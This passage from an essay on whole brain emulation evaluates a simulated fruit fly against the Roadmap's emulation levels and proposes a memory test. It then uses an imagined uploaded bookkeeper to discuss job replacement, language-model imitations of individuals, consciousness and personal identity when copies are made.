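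The model does not reach level 4, the species-generic emulation, because it cannot fly, court a mate or learn. Andregg acknowledges that the fly cannot form long-term memories, because the model's synapses have fixed strengths. Eon plans to scan the body as well, which would improve the fly's movements but not give the model a rule for learning.

The fly's wiring comes from one particular animal, but most of the rest of the model does not. The electrical constants come from the scientific literature, the visual model is a template trained on a task, and the walking imitates other flies. More importantly, wiring alone does not satisfy level 5, the individual brain emulation. If the scanned fly had learned to avoid a smell, and the memory had changed the strength of its synapses but not their number, the model would have lost it. Eon's posts contain no recording of that fly's brain activity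 and no test of anything it had learned. On this evidence, Carboncopies is right to call the result a generic model.

### Closer to one brain than to any other

The criterion for level 5 is comparative, so better data would not settle every question about it. The Roadmap requires that the emulation's activity "is more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". The natural reading is that the emulation must resemble the original more than it resembles any other brain, which a poor copy could do. For example, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, an emulation that scored 0.62 against the original fly and 0.60 against the nearest other fly would pass, although it isn't much like either.

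The sentence also has a second reading, in which the emulation must resemble the original more than any other brain does. Suppose the most similar living fly scores 0.85 against the original. With these invented numbers, the two readings give opposite results:

| Emulation | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the nearest other fly | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor copy | 0.62 | 0.60 | Passes | Fails, because 0.62 is below 0.85 |
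| Good copy | 0.93 | 0.94 | Fails | Passes, because 0.93 is above 0.85 |

The second reading makes more sense as a standard of quality, and it is especially demanding for flies, whose brains are much alike. But an emulation could pass while resembling another fly slightly more than the original, which is a weakness in a test of individuality. A sensible criterion would probably combine the two readings. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how to measure similarity, and with a gap as small as 0.02, the choice of measure could decide the result. They also require the emulation to retain most of the original's memories and skills, which would exclude the poor copy and suggests a more direct test.

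### Training the animal before the scan

The Roadmap describes that test in one sentence, under the milestone of emulating an invertebrate. Researchers could train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation retains the trained responses.

A good test would be to train some flies to avoid smell A and others to avoid smell B, scan them all, and have someone who doesn't know which fly is which test the emulations. An emulation that captured the individual would avoid the smell its original had learned to avoid, whereas emulations of a generic fly would all show the same preference, however realistic their behaviour. One correct result would mean little, since it would happen by chance half the time, but six in a row would happen by chance only 1 time in 64.

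A success would be strong evidence that the scan had captured at least one memory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the scan might have missed the memory, or the memory might be present but unable to affect the simulated legs' movements. The emulation could succeed without learning anything new, since a model with fixed synapses could still act on what the original fly had learned. Such a model would have part of what level 5 requires while failing level 4, so the levels are not strictly in order of difficulty.

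Neither of Eon's posts describes a test of this kind. The FlyWire fly can no longer be tested, since its brain images date from 2018 or earlier. A new attempt would need a freshly trained fly and a way to read the strength of its synapses from the scan. Reading synaptic strength from a scan is an unsolved problem that also limits emulation of the worm.

### A lower bar in 2025

Eon's fly does better by a more recent standard. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (which have no internal geometry) and operate at the timescale of spikes. The fly seems to meet four of these, but whether it meets the cell-type requirement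 is doubtful because the model distinguishes only between excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

Plasticity is not on the list, so a model could count as a minimal brain emulation even if it couldn't learn, which would rule it out at level 4. The definition only identifies candidates. The full report has separate scales for what a model can do, and one of them runs from no learning, where the fly would be, through learning over seconds and days, to learning over years.

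The web version also raises the threshold for calling a model "whole brain", from 90 per cent of the neurons to 95 per cent of them across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons in 2024, about 91 per cent of the 140,000 that Eon gives for its version. That could be enough to meet the old threshold but not the new one.

To verify accuracy, Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to controlled disturbances, such as switching a neuron on or off, as well as predictions of neural activity. Shiu and colleagues tested responses to disturbances well for two circuits. The embodied fly is an attempt to test behaviour, but it is a weak test of the brain model because trained controllers sit between the model and the body. Shiu is an author of the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon, as its website discloses. A definition that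 accepts point neurons and doesn't require learning suits his model, although point neurons are also a common choice for large simulations.

Eon said in March that it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads and would invite comments. An agreed framework would have been more useful before the announcement.

### A map with a nerve cord

On 3 September 2026, Google Research announced in *A connectomics milestone* that it had helped the Janelia research campus and others publish a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). It includes the nerve cord, which FlyWire lacks. Mineault calls this a potential game changer for simulations, because modellers can now follow signals from the brain through the cord towards the muscles. In principle, simulated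 neurons could take over some of the work of Eon's controllers, and walking could then count as emergent activity.

The first demonstrations did not get that far. Within days, programmers had connected versions of the male fly's brain to Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on a single song and did not work on others. Some other programmers had trained a flexible control system on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself with machine learning, which made the original wiring "beside the point". Six months after Andregg's announcement, Mineault's verdict was that "we have not uploaded flies".

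## A copied person: social role, consciousness and personal identity

Nobody has uploaded a person, or even a fly, so applying the Roadmap's last three criteria requires an imagined case. Suppose Ruth, a dying bookkeeper, pays a company to scan her brain. The scan destroys the brain, as the methods favoured in the Roadmap would. The company runs the resulting software with a simulated body, first as one copy and later as two. The software reaches level 5, so it has most of Ruth's memories and skills. This leaves open whether it can take over her job, whether it feels anything and whether it is Ruth.

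### Ruth's job

For a job, criterion 6a requires the emulation to perform all the tasks involved and be accepted in the role. Ruth's emulation might keep perfect accounts and still fail because her clients want a human bookkeeper, or because software can't legally sign a tax return. Since attitudes and laws differ between countries, the same emulation could meet 6a in one country but not in another.

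Sandberg and Bostrom write that, at the limit, the emulation would pass a "personalized Turing test". In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the personalized version, the judges know Ruth and try to tell whether replies come from her or from the emulation. Since the scan destroys her brain, she would have to record her replies in advance.

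Neither the job nor the conversation depends on how the software works. Zanichelli and colleagues give a language model trained on a diary as their example of a simulation. It involves no brain scan, parts list or simulated neurons, so it reaches none of levels 1 to 5. It could still write to Ruth's clients in her style, and a similar model with accounting software might do her whole job. Meeting 6a is therefore no evidence that a piece of software is an emulation. If 6a applies only to emulations, the language model doesn't qualify, but that is because it fails the lower levels.

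The Roadmap uses "person emulation" in two senses. Software that did Ruth's job without feeling anything would count as a person emulation under the Roadmap's table of criteria but not under its text, which requires consciousness.

### How well language models imitate particular people

Researchers have begun to test whether friends can tell a person from an AI imitation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of their own lead author by giving a language model his personality test results, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and access to an archive of 434,085 chat messages. The judges were friends who had known him for two to thirteen years. Each chatted for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players and then chose which one was him. The judges did not know that an AI was involved.

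The judges chose the language model over a friend imitating the man in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the man himself in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing, so the study doesn't establish that the model was more convincing than the friends or less convincing than the man.

People also found it hard to prove who they were. In 30 rounds with no AI, judges picked the real person only 17 times. If Ruth's emulation passed a test like this, that would be weak evidence that the scan had captured her, since her friends could probably pass it fairly often.

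The rules also discouraged the questions that would best separate an emulation from an imitation. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody could just ask about last year's birthday present. Zanichelli and colleagues expected a diary-trained model to invent memories. This one seldom did, perhaps because its instructions forbade it, but it also rarely used the biographical details in the archive. In one game the real man mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been for a bachelor party. The model received the same exchange but didn't respond to the reference. It was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

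The result also depends on who is judging. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, trained small models on ten years of a volunteer's messages and asked people to rank replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven friends ranked the real replies first more often than any model's. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations. An imitation of Ruth would presumably convince a new client more easily than it would convince her husband. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, found that a small model trained on a person's data and given a memory system passed for that person in 44 per cent of blind conversations. The best model that worked from instructions alone did so in 25 per cent.

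### Tests that look inside the model

The test battery that Linssen and Koene propose would be much harder for an imitation to pass. Some of the tests compare the timing of neurons' spikes, the correlations between neurons and the network's responses to stimuli. A language model has no neurons corresponding to Ruth's, so nobody could apply these tests to it. Other tests are standard psychological tasks, such as the Stroop test, in which Ruth would see the word "red" in green ink and have to answer "green". The battery would also include aptitude tests in her own field and questions about specific personal memories.

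Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient for assessing an emulation's fidelity. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tests or on what scores would be adequate. Waking up without a biological body might also change Ruth's personality, so different answers would not necessarily mean the copy was bad. Linssen and Koene suggest testing straight after the upload for this reason. A more basic difficulty is that the neural tests require recordings from the living Ruth for comparison, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that single-neuron recordings in humans cover only tiny volumes of brain.

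Some of the proposed tests come from consciousness research, such as checking whether the emulation understands scenes from a film, but these too measure what the emulation can do.

### Whether the emulation feels anything

Criterion 6b requires the emulation to have the same kind of subjective experience that Ruth's brain would have produced. When it drinks simulated coffee, for example, it must experience a taste like the one coffee had for Ruth.

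An engineer can aim for any level up to 6a without taking a view on consciousness, because these levels concern scans, neural activity, behaviour and acceptance, which other people can observe. Aiming for criterion 6b does require such a view. If software on silicon chips has Ruth's experiences, the same kind of experience can occur in two very different physical systems, as multiple realizability asserts. Sandberg and Bostrom consider physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, a convenient but not strictly necessary assumption, since some non-physicalist theories would also allow an emulation to have a mind.

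The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap also states that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. This seems too optimistic. An accurate emulation of Ruth will insist that it is conscious, whether or not it feels anything, because Ruth would have insisted on it. Success would count mainly against the view that software without experience could never behave like Ruth.

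The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the emulation would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with computer chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Her behaviour stays the same throughout, including what she says about her experience. If she is no longer conscious by the end, her consciousness either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually. The first would mean that replacing one neuron among billions was enough to end it. In the second case, Ruth would at some stage still think clearly, yet sincerely describe a vivid red while barely experiencing it. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her experience would not change.

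Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, gives critics of such arguments more exact terms. Brinz uses "simulation" for anything that shares a mathematical structure with its target, a broader use than the Roadmap's that includes Ruth's emulation. A duplicate must also have the same relevant physical properties and change through the same kind of causal process. For example, in a simple model of a forest fire, burning trees set light to their neighbours. A laptop simulates the fire with patterns of electric charge in its memory, whereas a chessboard covered in matches duplicates it, because the matches burn and heat spreads from one to the next.

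Ruth's emulation stores her neurons' voltages as binary numbers, and no voltage in the machine rises and falls in proportion to them. Brinz adds that the memory cells representing two connected neurons interact no more directly than those representing two unconnected ones.

None of this shows that the emulation lacks experience unless consciousness requires a duplicate of the brain's physical processes, which the two sides disagree about. Chalmers thinks the right pattern of causal relations among the parts is enough, whatever they are made of. His critics think that the material, or the way the parts physically act on each other, matters too. Brinz's definitions clarify the disagreement but don't settle it. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher whom Brinz quotes, argues that anything matching a neuron's inputs and outputs perfectly would have to be more like a duplicate neuron than a chip.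 If so, the surgeons could never carry out the replacement with ordinary electronics.

A brain made of chips also differs from a program. In Chalmers's thought experiment, every neuron is replaced by its own chip, physically connected to the others, whereas an emulation would probably run on general-purpose processors. A supporter could extend the thought experiment by merging the chips two at a time until only one processor remained. A critic who thinks causal contact between the parts matters would say that the merging destroys it.

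Someone could accept this criticism and still think that Ruth might have a mind on other hardware. Brinz argues that certain analog chips could duplicate neural computations, at least in simple models, because their voltages and resistances vary in proportion to the quantities they represent. Whether duplicating the computations is enough for consciousness again depends on which physical details one thinks are relevant.

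### What theories of consciousness imply

The answer also depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, as Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More*. In the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. In the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other mental processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so Ruth's emulation could be conscious under either. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the specific machinery of neurons, which a digital emulation doesn't have.

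One of Block's arguments uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can usually report only three or four of the letters. But if a cue then directs them to one row, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is, which suggests that they saw all twelve. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, which would be a problem for the workspace theory. Even if he is right, this is far from showing that consciousness requires biology, because consciousness might depend on some other function that software could also perform.

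Mandelbaum thinks the biological theory is credible enough to justify scepticism about emulation, though he doesn't endorse it. He adds that drugs and hormones alter people's moods without altering their wiring. He concludes that either the biological theory is true or the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, in which case emulation would need far more data than its supporters hope.

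Much of this argues against copying a connectome alone, which was never the Roadmap's plan. Its detail level 6, for instance, includes neurotransmitter concentrations. The point about drugs and hormones is therefore mostly an argument for a more detailed model. The biological theory is a more serious objection because it would exclude every digital emulation, however detailed.

Mandelbaum also suggests that an upload without feelings might do nothing at all, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Failing 6b could then mean failing 6a. This is plausible for a crude model that leaves out the chemistry of motivation, but less so for Ruth's emulation, which by assumption reproduces the brain activity that got her to her desk in the morning. Her emulation would still do the accounts, even if one denied that it wanted to.

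### One copy of Ruth

Criterion 6c allows two ways for the emulation to continue Ruth's mind. It may be numerically the same person as Ruth, just as the woman who wakes on Tuesday is the same person who fell asleep on Monday. Being exactly alike is not enough for this. Two new coins can be exactly alike and still be two coins, so even a perfect physical copy of Ruth might not be her. Alternatively, the emulation may be a "surviving continuer". Sandberg and Bostrom don't define the phrase, but it presumably means someone who is not strictly identical to Ruth but in whom she survives.

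Either way, Ruth must have reason before the scan to care about the emulation's future as her own. Suppose the company finds a bug that would give the emulation a month of migraines, and offers to fix it if Ruth pays a fee before the scan. She might pay out of kindness, as she might for a stranger. But to satisfy 6c, she must have the same sort of reason to pay as she would if the migraines were going to be hers.

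Linssen and Koene write briefly that an emulation is implied to preserve a person's identity because its data come from that person's brain. This inference is harder to defend if two emulations are made from the same data.

### Two copies of Ruth

Call the original woman R and the two copies A and B. Copy A keeps the accounts, while copy B has retired to a simulated beach. Numerical identity is symmetric and transitive, so if A is the same person as R, and B is the same person as R, then A and B must be the same person as each other:

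A = R and B = R together imply A = B

But A and B are two people, because the company could switch off B while A carried on working. So at most one of them can be Ruth, and since both came from the same scan by the same process, neither has the better claim. The natural conclusion is that neither is numerically identical to her.

When only A was running, this argument didn't apply, and A might have been Ruth. So whether A is Ruth can depend on whether a technician has started B, even though B makes no difference to A's memories, character or experience. This is even stranger if the company starts B a year after A, because either A stops being Ruth at that moment or coming second is enough to rule B out.

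One can avoid this by denying that a copy is ever numerically identical to Ruth, even when there is only one copy. It is also logically possible that two people shared Ruth's body all along and separated at the scan, though few of her friends would have said she was two people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded instead from such cases that survival doesn't require identity. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, summarises his view as holding that personal identity has no stronger justification than psychological continuity, the intricate connections between a person's earlier and later thoughts. Suppose that A alone would give Ruth everything she has reason to want from survival. Starting B takes none of that away, so she still has it when both copies are running, even though neither is identical to her. Identity was therefore not what mattered. This view fits the Roadmap's "surviving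 continuer", and both copies could meet 6c in that sense.

The argument works only if a single copy would have been as good as ordinary survival. People who think a copy is a new person start from a case in which the scan leaves Ruth unharmed, and she goes home while the emulation starts work. If she then learned that she would die that evening, the emulation's good health would hardly console her. That suggests the emulation is someone else, and destroying Ruth's brain during the scan could not change that.

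Both arguments rely on the principle that what a copy is to Ruth doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else. Parfit's supporters start from a lone copy, which seems to be a success, and must conclude that the dying Ruth ought to be consoled. Their opponents start from a copy of a woman who is still alive, and must conclude that Ruth gains nothing for herself by paying for the scan. Logic alone doesn't decide between these starting points.

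Kent thinks Parfit may be right given what is known now, but that new facts could count against him. Before genetics, people could reasonably believe that being a child's father meant acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact, which many people now consider important. A science of consciousness might likewise give people reason to think that a person can have only one successor, or that software on a standard computer never counts as one. This is a fair reason for caution but a weak argument against Parfit, because Kent says nobody can currently imagine what the further facts would be.

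### What people in the field expect

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 practitioners invited, 22 responded. One question was whether an optimal emulation would be genuine revival for the respondent, with continuity of experience.

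| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be | 4 | 18% |

73 per cent of respondents at least leaned towards revival and 23 per cent at least leaned against it. The respondents were a small group with more reason than most people to want the answer to be yes. Some answers may also be guesses about other people, because respondents who didn't want biostasis for themselves were asked to answer as someone they knew who had signed up.

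Philosophers are more divided about a similar case, the teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds a copy elsewhere. In a survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, about 40 per cent of philosophers considered this death and 35 per cent survival. The teletransporter's copy has a biological brain, so anyone who doubts that software can be conscious has an additional reason to reject emulation.

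Even supporters of emulation disagree about whether deleting a copy of a person would be acceptable. Some believe that each copy becomes a distinct person as soon as it branches off, so switching it off would kill someone. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a copy may sometimes be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

The copies' own opinions would not help much. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn what it was. If Ruth entered the scanner expecting to wake up as software, A and B will each report that she did.
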